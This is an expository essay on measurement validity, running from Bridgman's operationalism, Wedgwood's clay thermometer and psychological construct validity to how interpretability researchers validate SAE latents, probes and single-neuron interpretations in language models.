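Bridgman's main example is length. To measure a house lot, we lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod up to the mark, and count how many times we do this. For a large piece of land, a surveyor measures only one baseline this way and then sights a distant point from both ends. If the baseline is b and the two sight lines make angles α and β with it, the distance from the first end to the point is

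d = b sin β / sin(α + β)

With a baseline of 100 metres and an angle of 80 degrees at each end, the point is calculated to be about 288 metres away. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that triangles made of light obey Euclid's geometry. Bridgman called length measured with a rod "tactual" and length calculated from angles "optical", and he thought that strictly they should have different names. Physicists may use one name because the two procedures have given the same numbers wherever anyone has tried both, but he considered this a practical convenience that a more accurate experiment could upset.

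Beyond the solar system, astronomers cannot check the optical method with a rod, and for the most distant stars even the angles are too small to use. They then rely on assumptions, for example that a star's type indicates its true brightness. At the other extreme, physicists of Bridgman's day gave the diameter of an electron as 10⁻¹³ centimetres, a number they got by putting experimental data into the equations of electrodynamics. Testing whether those equations hold at such a small scale would require measuring lengths there, and the only lengths available came from the equations.

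The rule is useful for cases like the electron's diameter. A reader who sees the diameter given in centimetres may take it for an independent fact that could support the theory, but asking for the measuring operation immediately shows that it was derived from the theory.

The rule also ends some arguments that no measurement could settle. One of Bridgman's examples is whether everything in the universe, measuring rods included, might be growing at the same rate. Another is the length of a moving streetcar. We could board it and measure it with a metre stick, or two people on the street could mark where its front and back are at the same instant and measure the distance between the marks. The results agree when the car is standing still. At very high speed, the first procedure would give the same length as when the car was still, and the second would give a shorter one. Instead of arguing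 about which is the car's real length, people can say which procedure they mean.

### Wedgwood's clay

In the 1780s, the potter Josiah Wedgwood tried something close to Bridgman's rule, but did not stay with it. He needed to know how hot his kilns were, at temperatures that boil mercury and melt glass. Workmen spoke of red, bright red and white heat, but white heat covered everything from the melting point of copper to his hottest furnace. *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782) describes how he first tried pieces of clay that changed colour in the fire, then used the shrinkage of clay instead.

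His gauge consisted of two brass rulers 24 inches long, set half an inch apart at one end and three-tenths at the other. An unfired piece of clay just fitted the wide end. After firing, it slid further in, and the mark where it stopped was the reading. The scale had 240 degrees, each standing for a shrinkage of one six-hundredth of the clay's original width. Zero was a red heat visible in daylight. Silver melted at 28 degrees and cast iron at 130. The gauge was immediately useful for comparing furnaces. At one glassworks the furnace for flint glass reached 114 degrees, while another did the same job at 70.

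This was a new scale for a new range, with no claim about how it related to mercury thermometers, which is all that Bridgman's rule would have allowed. Yet Wedgwood and his readers wanted to know what the degrees were in Fahrenheit. In 1784 Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, used the expansion of a piece of silver to bridge the gap between the two instruments:

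| Heat | Silver gauge | Fahrenheit | Clay degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spring water | 0 | 50 | – |
| Boiling water | 8 | 212 | – |
| Boiling mercury | 27½ | 600 | – |
| Low red heat | 66 | 1,370 (calculated) | 2¼ |
| Stronger red heat | 92 | 1,890 (calculated) | 6¼ |

The first three rows make one silver division worth about 20°F, which gives the calculated figures in the last two. Four clay degrees therefore cover 520°F, or 130 each, and a clay reading W converts to

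F = 1,077.5 + 130W

By this formula, silver melts at 4,717°F and cast iron at 17,977°F. Silver actually melts at about 1,763°F. Wedgwood had compared the clay with the silver over only four degrees of his clay scale and extended the line to 240. The silver comparison was already wrong within those four degrees, since it gave 1,890°F for a fire in which the silver was still solid.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell that Wedgwood's temperatures were absurd without relying on another thermometer. He pointed out that anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, and that the little extra fuel and draught needed to melt it could not make a fire more than four times as hot. He also refused to believe that cast iron melts 5,000 degrees above the heat at which smiths weld iron, because welding is the beginning of melting. Wedgwood had presented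 that result as a correction of common opinion, but common opinion was right. Sagredo's thermoscope, by contrast, was right when it contradicted people's feelings about well water, so a surprising reading alone does not show whether to trust the instrument.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang uses this episode to explain how people can extend a concept beyond the reach of their instruments. Burning more fuel makes things hotter. Hot things cool in cold air, and two objects in contact move towards the same temperature. Potters and chemists relied on these facts in kilns as they did in kitchens. None of these operations measures temperature, but together they gave "hotter" a meaning in the kiln before any instrument worked there, so Daniell had something to check the clay's readings against.

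Wedgwood relied on the same kind of knowledge when his clay proved unreliable. In 1782 he had offered the Royal Society part of a clay bed, enough to supply the world "for numerous ages". He reports in *Additional Observations on Making a Thermometer* (1786) that pieces of one clay shrank differently depending on how hard a workman had pressed them, so they would have failed the kind of comparison that Regnault later made. Clay from the adjoining pit shrank differently again. Some clays shrank up to about the melting heat of cast iron and then swelled, so a hotter fire gave a lower reading. He rejected those clays, which he would have had no grounds to do if heat in a kiln meant only the shrinkage of a given clay. He eventually mixed alum earth into a Cornish clay until it matched the original pieces, mainly so that the degrees he had already published would keep their numbers.

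### Objections and replies

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would fragment science. If every procedure defined its own concept, there would be as many lengths and temperatures as ways of measuring them, and science would lose the simple laws that connect one quantity with many observations.

Bridgman's own results show both why he was cautious and the problem with taking his rule literally. He used two pressure scales, one for experiments on volume and one for experiments on electrical resistance. He had made them agree below 30 kilobars (roughly 30,000 atmospheres), but they diverged above that. Barium's volume changed abruptly at 59 kilobars on the first scale, and its resistance changed abruptly at 78 on the second. Taken literally, the rule means that these findings concern two different properties and so do not conflict. As *Pressure Calibration to 100 kbar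 Based on the Compression of NaCl* recounts, Kennedy and LaMori proposed that both changes were the same transformation and that the volume scale was right. Barnett, Bennion and Hall then confirmed that there was a single transformation by measuring the volume and resistance of one piece of barium together, without calibrating the pressure. Bridgman was right to warn that scales that agree in one range may not agree in the next, but physicists learned more by asking which scale was wrong than they would have by keeping two concepts of pressure.

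He never ruled out such unity, but he wanted people to demonstrate it rather than assume it. Even in 1927 he held that some theoretical quantities, such as stress inside a solid body, are real because several physically distinct operations can be used to determine them.

The philosopher Donald Gillies pressed a second objection, which matters most for validation. If the procedure defines the concept, the procedure is valid by definition, so nobody can ask whether a clay pyrometer measures heat correctly or whether a questionnaire measures anxiety. This objection succeeds against Bridgman's sentence about synonymy, and in 1938 he conceded that the sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now wrote that to know what someone means by a term, we must know the conditions under which they would use it. Measuring is only one of a term's uses, so a measurement can be wrong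 by the standard of the others.

Defining an operation without bringing in theory is also hard. The surveyor's procedure relies on trigonometry and a belief about light. Bridgman accepted calculations, which he called "paper-and-pencil" operations, and mental operations such as counting. The physicist Henry Margenau objected that if all of these count, almost any concept passes the test and the rule is trivial, but if only laboratory procedures count, the rule excludes much of physics. Bridgman still preferred instruments but never justified the preference. By 1953 he disliked the word "operationalism" and complained that he had "created a Frankenstein". He admitted that year that he had not worked out what makes an operation suitable.

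Recent defenders of operational definitions still ask for measuring operations but no longer claim that these are a concept's whole meaning. The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks operational definitions remain useful in psychology as provisional research tools, though she thinks only a second generation of operationist psychologists fully understood them this way. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, but he did not deny that hunger is a feeling. On Feest's reading, such a definition specifies a concept only partially and provisionally. If a sick rat ignores food after a day without it, a psychologist who treats the definition this way can say that the measure has failed for that rat.

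Chang similarly treats operations as a way to test a concept against experience at more points, so that more claims about it can turn out false. This version survives Gillies's objection, but it is less decisive than the original, because when several uses of a word all contribute to its meaning, they can conflict, and no rule settles in advance which should take priority. Some critics hold that we need a theory to tell whether two measures track one property or two properties that happen to agree. Chang thinks ordinary interventions are sometimes enough, and the barium experiment seems to support him.

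### "A feature is whatever the sparse autoencoder finds"

An interpretability researcher tired of arguing about definitions might adopt this sentence as a rule. Two laboratories using the same SAE and the same text would then get the same feature count. Whether the picture network's features are "red" and "cube" or "red cube" and "red egg" would no longer be a matter of taste, because the SAE returns one or the other. Researchers would also have to specify the full operation, as Bridgman did with his metre stick: the layer, the training text, the number of dictionary entries, the strength of the pressure towards sparsity, and the random starting values.

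Each of those details then becomes part of what "feature" means. Suppose an SAE with 16,000 entries has a latent for refusing requests, and an SAE with 64,000 entries has several narrower latents instead. Under the rule, the two SAEs measure different things that share a name, so their results do not conflict.

The problem is worse when a latent is missing. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusal, and the rule prevents us from saying that they missed something. If a feature is by definition whatever an SAE finds, the model had no refusal feature until a researcher trained an SAE on chat conversations, although nothing in the model had changed. An SAE also could not report too many features, because every latent would count as one, even if the network's weights were random. "SAEs find a network's features" would then be true by definition, like "clay shrinks as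 much as it shrinks", and no experiment could count for or against it.

Tolman's way of defining hunger suggests a weaker rule, under which a latent is a provisional sign of a feature and the results of other operations can override it. If developers train a model until it refuses twice as many requests, something inside it has changed, whatever the SAE shows. If overwriting some activations reliably stops the refusals and no latent corresponds to those activations, that is evidence that the SAE missed a feature.

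This puts interpretability researchers in Daniell's position, with less to rely on. He could count on every reader to agree that more fuel makes a hotter fire, but researchers who disagree about what a feature is will also disagree about which experiments should overrule an SAE. Wedgwood could also compare his clay with silver over a range of four degrees. The small artificial networks whose features are known in advance share no such range with language models, so researchers have no overlap in which to check that success on the small networks carries over.

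## Psychological tests: validating a measure of something no one can observe

In 1950 a committee of the American Psychological Association began working out what research a psychologist should do before publishing a test. Some tests were easy to validate, such as a block puzzle that a factory gives job applicants. The factory can compare applicants' scores with their later output without knowing what the puzzle measures. Tests of anxiety or creativity were harder, because no one can directly observe how anxious or creative a person is. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases. Cronbach and Meehl, who had both served on the committee, explained how researchers could gather evidence for it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

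### No accepted criterion

The usual way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what the test was meant to measure. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

Checking a test against a criterion assumes that the criterion is better than the test. Suppose a psychologist suspects that people who count the dots when shown a dotted figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates one easygoing patient, who never counts dots, as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening blotters is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. If the psychologist looks for a third measure to validate the psychiatrist's ratings, that measure will need validating too.

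Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating a test by a pattern of results rather than searching for a criterion. In their main example, a questionnaire correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the questionnaire is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. The questionnaire might also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. It might have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, although an ambition test should correlate with them to some degree. Anxiety would then explain the results better than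 ambition does, even though none of the measures is an accepted standard of anxiety.

### The nomological network

To predict such a pattern, the psychologist needs a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called this theory a nomological network, a set of connected laws in which the construct appears. ("Nomological", like Chang's "nomic", means law-like.) Some laws connect a construct with something observable, such as anxiety with sweating. Others connect two constructs, such as anxiety and self-confidence, or two observable things, such as sweating before a psychology exam and sweating before a mathematics exam. At least some of the laws must lead to testable predictions.

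The network also gives the construct its meaning. Cronbach and Meehl therefore accepted that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety is, and would not until they had found all the laws involving it. Research could start with a rough network and improve it.

But researchers can validate a measure for each other only if they accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others, and another also includes hostility that people keep to themselves, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Interpretability researchers have this problem with "feature". A direction that predicts a concept and steers the output satisfies one of their definitions, but someone who uses "feature" to mean a variable in the model's algorithm will want other evidence.

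### When a prediction fails

If students with high questionnaire scores sweat no more than other students, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety. Or it may measure anxiety well, and the theory that anxious people sweat more under threat may be wrong. Or the students may not have believed that they had failed the exam. In symbols, the prediction P follows only from the test interpretation T, the theory N and the experimental assumptions E taken together:

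(T and N and E) → P,  so  not P → (not T or not N or not E)

Logic alone does not show which of the three to give up. Cronbach and Meehl recommended looking at the earlier evidence for each. If many unrelated experiments support the theory, the test is more likely to be wrong. If the test has a long record of successful predictions, it may be better to change the theory. In most of psychology, neither the theory nor the test had such strong support. Psychologists seldom had a fact as well established as the melting of silver, which Daniell had used to dispute Wedgwood's temperatures.

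After a failed prediction, a researcher could always save the test by changing the theory, for example by splitting anxiety into two types and saying that the test measures only one. Cronbach and Meehl allowed this if the researcher tested the revised theory on new data, normally before publishing it. Meanwhile, clinicians should treat the failed prediction as a reason not to use the test.

They also thought of validity as a matter of degree. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires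 some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 0.60², or 36%. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%.

### Two traits and two methods

The lower bound is tentative because the test and the puzzle might correlate for a reason other than creativity, such as a liking for puzzles. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) offered a way to detect this. It treated every score as depending on both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and computes all the correlations between the scores.

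One of their examples uses real data on people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. Some questions were in words and others in pictures:

| | Mechanical, words | Electrical, words | Mechanical, pictures | Electrical, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, words | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, words | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictures | **0.61** | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Electrical, pictures | 0.49 | **0.51** | 0.64 | (0.67) |

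The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test's results are. The bold numbers compare two methods of measuring the same trait. They are well above zero, so the two methods agree, which is called convergent evidence.

Discriminant evidence is the expected lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. At a minimum, the bold numbers should be higher than 0.45 and 0.49, the correlations between tests that differ in both topic and format. They are, though for electrical knowledge only just. Ideally, they should also be higher than 0.63 and 0.64, the correlations between different topics in the same format, and here the tests fail. People's scores on mechanical questions in words are a slightly better guide to their scores on electrical questions in words than to their scores on mechanical questions in pictures. (With three or more traits, Campbell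 and Fiske also wanted the traits to show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method.)

Sharing a format raises the correlation between tests more than sharing a topic does. On average, tests that share neither correlate 0.47. Sharing the topic raises this by 0.09, to 0.56, while sharing the format raises it by 0.165, to 0.635. The increase from format is shared method variance, the part of the agreement that comes from how people were tested and not from what they know. Dividing 0.47, 0.165 and 0.09 by the average reliability, 0.77, attributes about 61% of the reliable variation to something all four tests share, 21% to format and 12% to topic. Campbell and Fiske report nearly the same estimates from the psychologist P. E. Vernon.

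The 61% is hard to interpret. It could reflect workshop experience, which would teach people both subjects. It could also come from the multiple-choice format or from how conscientiously people take tests. Distinguishing these explanations would require more varied methods and less closely related traits.

When two traits are measured by the same method, the method itself can make them correlate, and this can be mistaken for a finding about the traits. In another study, 57 people described their attitudes towards their father, their boss and their peers in an interview and on a trait checklist. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated 0.64, as they should if people have a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to boss and peers correlated 0.76, even though peers have no authority. The interview and checklist measures of the same attitude correlated 0.40 for the father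 and −0.10 for the boss. Much of the 0.64 evidently came from using interviews to measure both attitudes. Campbell and Fiske found that most of the matrices they could assemble from the literature had a similar problem, with more variation due to method than to trait.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. The classic example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Its parts correlated with each other no better than they did with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no evidence that it measured a separate ability.

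Campbell and Fiske presented their approach as a departure from Bridgman's rule that each measuring procedure defines its own concept. Because a researcher with only one procedure cannot tell how much of a score reflects the trait and how much reflects the method, Campbell and Fiske asked for at least two procedures, as different as possible. They treated agreement between very similar procedures as evidence only of reliability.

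### A matrix for a probe and an SAE

The same layout works for a neural network. In a hypothetical example, a researcher runs 1,000 texts through a language model and measures two concepts, positive sentiment and formal tone. For each concept, the researcher trains a probe on labelled texts and finds an SAE latent that seems to match. To estimate reliability, the researcher compares two probes trained on different halves of the labelled texts, and matching latents from two SAE training runs.

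| Invented numbers | Sentiment, probe | Formality, probe | Sentiment, SAE | Formality, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, probe | (0.95) | | | |
| Formality, probe | 0.60 | (0.93) | | |
| Sentiment, SAE | **0.55** | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Formality, SAE | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.35 | (0.88) |

The probe and the latent for each concept agree moderately well, and much better than measures that share neither concept nor method, which correlate 0.20 and 0.15. But the two probes correlate 0.60, while the two latents correlate only 0.35. The lower correlations make it doubtful that the model ties positive sentiment to formality, as a researcher who used only probes might report. Perhaps the labelled texts included many cheerful press releases and many angry, informal complaints, so each probe learned some cues for the other concept. The researcher could check by training new probes on texts in which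 sentiment and formality are unrelated.

The bold numbers are also somewhat suspect, because both methods read the same activations and treat a concept as a single direction. If the researcher picked the two latents out of thousands because they matched the labels used to train the probes, some of the agreement was guaranteed. Overwriting the activations and checking whether the model then writes more cheerfully would be a more independent method. The choice of concepts also limits the result. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a researcher can only show that a trait differs from the others in the matrix, so a sentiment measure that is distinct from formality might still be a measure of praise.

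### One intelligence or many abilities

Intelligence testing shows how little we can learn from agreement between tests about what produces the scores. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Early psychologists explained this with a single ability, usually called *g*, for general intelligence. They supported this explanation with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could account for a set of correlations.

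Even if there is one such variable, the method does not show what it is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities share a factor, and interprets it as skill with words. The researcher then finds that a wooden-block test with mimed instructions also depends strongly on that factor, and has to reinterpret it.

There may also be no single variable to measure. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) describes a rival theory by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. For example, a child who reads well learns more from arithmetic lessons, and arithmetic may help with spatial puzzles.

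A simplified calculation shows why scores may not distinguish the theories. On the single-factor theory, a person's score on each of three tests could be 0.71 × *g* plus a part specific to that test. Any two tests then correlate 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. On the other theory, let v, a and s be a person's separate advantages in vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, all unrelated and equally variable across people. Each ability also gains a fifth of the other two:

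V = v + 0.2(A + S)
A = a + 0.2(V + S)
S = s + 0.2(V + A)

Solving these equations gives V = 1.11v + 0.28a + 0.28s, with the same pattern for A and S. Any two abilities again correlate at 0.5, although this theory includes no general ability. If all the underlying quantities follow bell curves, the two theories predict exactly the same distribution of scores once the scales match, so testing more people would not help to tell them apart.

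An experiment could distinguish the two theories. If teaching raises a child's v by one point, the theory of interacting abilities predicts a gain of 0.28 in arithmetic and in spatial reasoning. The *g* theory predicts no gain unless the teaching also raised *g*. With real children, it is hard to be sure what the teaching changed. Eronen describes the debate as far from settled, but thinks interacting abilities explain the results at least as well as *g* does.

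Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor found by comparing people need not act as a cause inside any one of them. Interpretability researchers can more easily check for causes inside a single network, because they can run many texts through it and change its activations directly. But latents that activate together could still reflect either one variable or several components that drive each other, and the correlations alone would not show which.

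### Whether the attribute must exist

In the 2000s some psychologists argued that the nomological network had made validity depend too much on the evidence and too little on the thing measured. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If the theory of interacting abilities is right, an intelligence test is not a valid measure of *g*, even if its scores fit a network of predictions, because there is no *g* to cause the scores.

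On the causal account of validity, a researcher who calls a test valid claims that the attribute it is meant to measure causes the scores. The account does not provide a new way to check this claim, which may be false for many psychological concepts. Eronen's example is "impaired concentration", a symptom of several mental disorders. Some patients use the phrase when their mind goes blank, others when unwanted thoughts interrupt them, and others when they drift off topic. If these experiences have different causes and effects, no single condition called impaired concentration produces the answers on a questionnaire. Eronen thinks they are only superficially alike, not three forms of one condition. He argues that most psychological concepts are similarly unclear, so psychologists usually have no good grounds for assuming that the attribute they name causes the scores.

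Yet the scores are often useful. Intelligence tests help predict school results, and people's ratings of their own happiness often predict decisions such as changing jobs better than economic variables do. Eronen compares this with a barometer, which helps people predict storms although it doesn't cause them. He therefore recommends a second, weaker kind of validity, which researchers judge separately for each intended use. But anyone who relies on this weaker kind needs to know when the correlation will break down. Pumping air into the room, for example, would raise the barometer's reading without changing the weather.

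A probe easily satisfies half of the causal account. It computes its output from the network's activations, so differences in the activations cause differences in the readings. This does not show that the activations contain a single attribute that deserves the name "sentiment", rather than several that the training labels happened to group together, as "impaired concentration" groups different experiences.

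### Order without quantity

Joel Michell raises an even more basic objection in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He argues that anyone who wants to measure an attribute must both build a procedure that assigns numbers and show that the attribute is a quantity, so that one difference in it can be twice as large as another. On his account, psychologists adopted a definition of measurement that drew attention away from the second task.

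Whether a scale captures more than order matters whenever researchers take averages. Suppose two patients in one group score 1 and 9 on an anxiety scale, and two in another group score 4 and 5. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If we replace each score with its square root, all four patients stay in the same order, but the averages become 2 and 2.12, so the second group now looks more anxious. If anxiety has only an order, as a thermoscope's readings did, neither scale is the right one and it makes no sense to ask which group is more anxious on average. The same question applies to an SAE latent's average activation. An average twice as high on one set of texts as on another does not show that the network represents twice as much of anything.

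Doubts like Michell's go back at least to the nineteenth century. The physiologist Johannes von Kries could not make sense of the idea that one pain could be exactly ten times as strong as another. The mathematician Jules Tannery noted that if an object in the hand grows steadily hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually becomes pain, which is a different kind of sensation, not a larger amount of the same one.

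Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates two complaints that critics often treat as one. The first is that a particular questionnaire gives no evidence that the attribute is quantitative, which leaves open that a better instrument could. The second is that the attribute itself has only an order, so no instrument could measure it as a quantity. He thinks Michell's argument for the second complaint relies on a description of the attributes that psychologists who hope to measure them quantitatively do not have to accept. These psychologists would still have to supply an alternative description and show that it works, which he considers a serious burden.

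### Theories that nobody refutes

Cronbach and Meehl intended their method to be strict, and wrote that a single contrary finding from sound research could bring down a whole theoretical structure. Critics reply that psychologists rarely apply it strictly enough for that to happen. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* finds that few researchers test their measures against a network as advised, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) cites a review of articles in a leading social psychology journal. Most of the articles reported no evidence of validity for their constructs, and those that did usually just cited another article. Reliability gets more attention, probably because researchers can calculate it with a standard formula.

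A vague network can also be consistent with almost any result. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is a personality scale developed on patients diagnosed as psychopathic. In Minnesota, hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors and high school dropouts also scored high. Cronbach and Meehl counted such varied successes as modest support, because clinicians who knew the scale could guess them. But experts asked about the hunters predicted a high score on this scale, on a different one, or on both. Because that prediction allows three outcomes, it is harder to refute and so provides weaker support.

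Research on "ego depletion" shows what can happen when both the theory and the measures are loose. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just resisted a plate of cookies will give up sooner on a hard puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support it, but when many laboratories together repeated one experiment, they found an effect close to zero. The theory may be wrong, or the tasks used to test it may not tire people's self-control. Another study found no evidence that one widely used task, crossing out letters according to complicated rules, affects self-control at all. Eronen and Bringmann report that the evidence is still inconclusive. They also recall Meehl's complaint that psychologists seldom refute theories and instead lose interest in them.

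### What psychologists took from the thermometer

Cronbach and Meehl compared psychological tests with thermometers in 1955. People came to trust mercury thermometers over touch, and psychologists similarly came to trust Alfred Binet's intelligence test over teachers' judgments, even though they had first valued the test because it agreed with those judgments. By then, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would ask what had misled the teachers. The comparison is incomplete because physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat, while psychologists still disagree about what produces intelligence scores.

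Later writers have used the history of temperature measurement to answer Michell. Larroulet Philippi counts Bringmann and Eronen (2016) among those who accept that today's psychological measures are not quantitative but expect that some attributes will become measurable. Temperature took centuries to become measurable, and no single test proved that it was a quantity. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits the chemist Joseph Black's work, around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish instruments that measure amounts of temperature from those that only rank it. Michell replies that the success with temperature does not show that every attribute that varies in degree is a quantity. That seems right, so the history is a reason to keep trying to measure attributes such as anxiety and happiness, but not evidence that they are quantities.

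*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that psychology has progressed slowly partly because researchers have neglected the problem De Luc and Regnault faced, which is how to find the function that relates a reading to a quantity nobody can observe. Eronen and Bringmann recommend epistemic iteration but stress that it requires robust phenomena, meaning results that researchers can reproduce in several independent ways. Many areas of psychology have few results as dependable as the melting point of ice.

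Psychologists also have to be willing to change the concept. Eronen and Bringmann point out that the definition of major depression has hardly changed since the 1970s, even though two people can have the diagnosis without sharing a symptom. Research on memory has gone better. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus studied memory as one thing. Later psychologists separated memory for facts and events from other kinds, then separated facts from events, and they are still revising these divisions as evidence comes in.

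## Single neurons: the dispute over whether each one has one job

Interpretability researchers first used the single neuron as their unit of study. By 2023 many had switched to learned units such as SAE latents, because neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake and that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. Other researchers published tests and objections within weeks. Some of their results conflict with his, but others concern a different property with the same name.

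### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and colleagues published a study of InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They also found a car signal that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the signal in those neurons so that later ones could recover it.

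Superposition became the leading explanation for why a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. If a network overlaps these things only to save space, many other arrangements would have worked almost as well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about how the network works from knowing which ones share a neuron.

Two scores from 2023 seemed to confirm that neurons were unreadable. Anthropic (2023) had a person rate neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had one language model describe another's neurons, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Anthropic concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for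 human understanding".

### The case for one main job

Cammarata now thinks both famous examples were errors. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes the new evidence. The old method generated an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training pictures included many animals, so whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team generated images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looked for what lowers each neuron's value. On their account, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat raise its value, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it.

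The fireboat is better evidence for this label than the cats and cars are, because the description "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a fireboat. The team found that the dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera squarely, which can include both dogs and cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

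He also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to Leiphone, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten then covered a broader category, rather than the mix of unrelated features that superposition would seem to predict, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence about that layer, but superposition may not predict such mixing there. In Elhage and colleagues' toy network, the representations of inputs overlapped only when each input was usually absent, and most photographs contain curves.

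Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why neurons still respond to surprising mixtures of inputs. In this account, a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related patterns during training, and from those to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

This explanation could account for almost any combination of things a neuron responds to, because a patient enough reader can find a chain of associations between any two things. Researchers can test it by looking at the intermediate steps. If it is right, the neuron should respond to "diy", and should have learned it before "do it yourself". Under superposition, two unrelated things could share a neuron without anything in between. Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds everywhere he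 has looked.

His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have a single main job, though many also have minor, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

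a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the layer, g and u are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a gate that lets positive numbers through and brings most negative ones close to zero. When the gate is open, the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u · x. Each neuron therefore has a positive and a negative pole, which Cammarata counts separately. A hundred neurons have 200 poles, of which about 20 would lack a single main job. Those 20 could belong to as few as ten neurons or as many as twenty, so 80 to 90 of the hundred neurons would have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs could differ.

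Cammarata says the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata does not think a single score matters much, and says he put the number back because early reviewers felt lost without one.

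### Defining a neuron by its role

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, defines a neuron's job more carefully. Its method traces which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron in each context and which later parts use its output, then groups contexts with similar connections into modes. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for "tornado". Both words end in "ado", so someone looking for a single job could still find one, but the method counts two modes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

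They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). In one test, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

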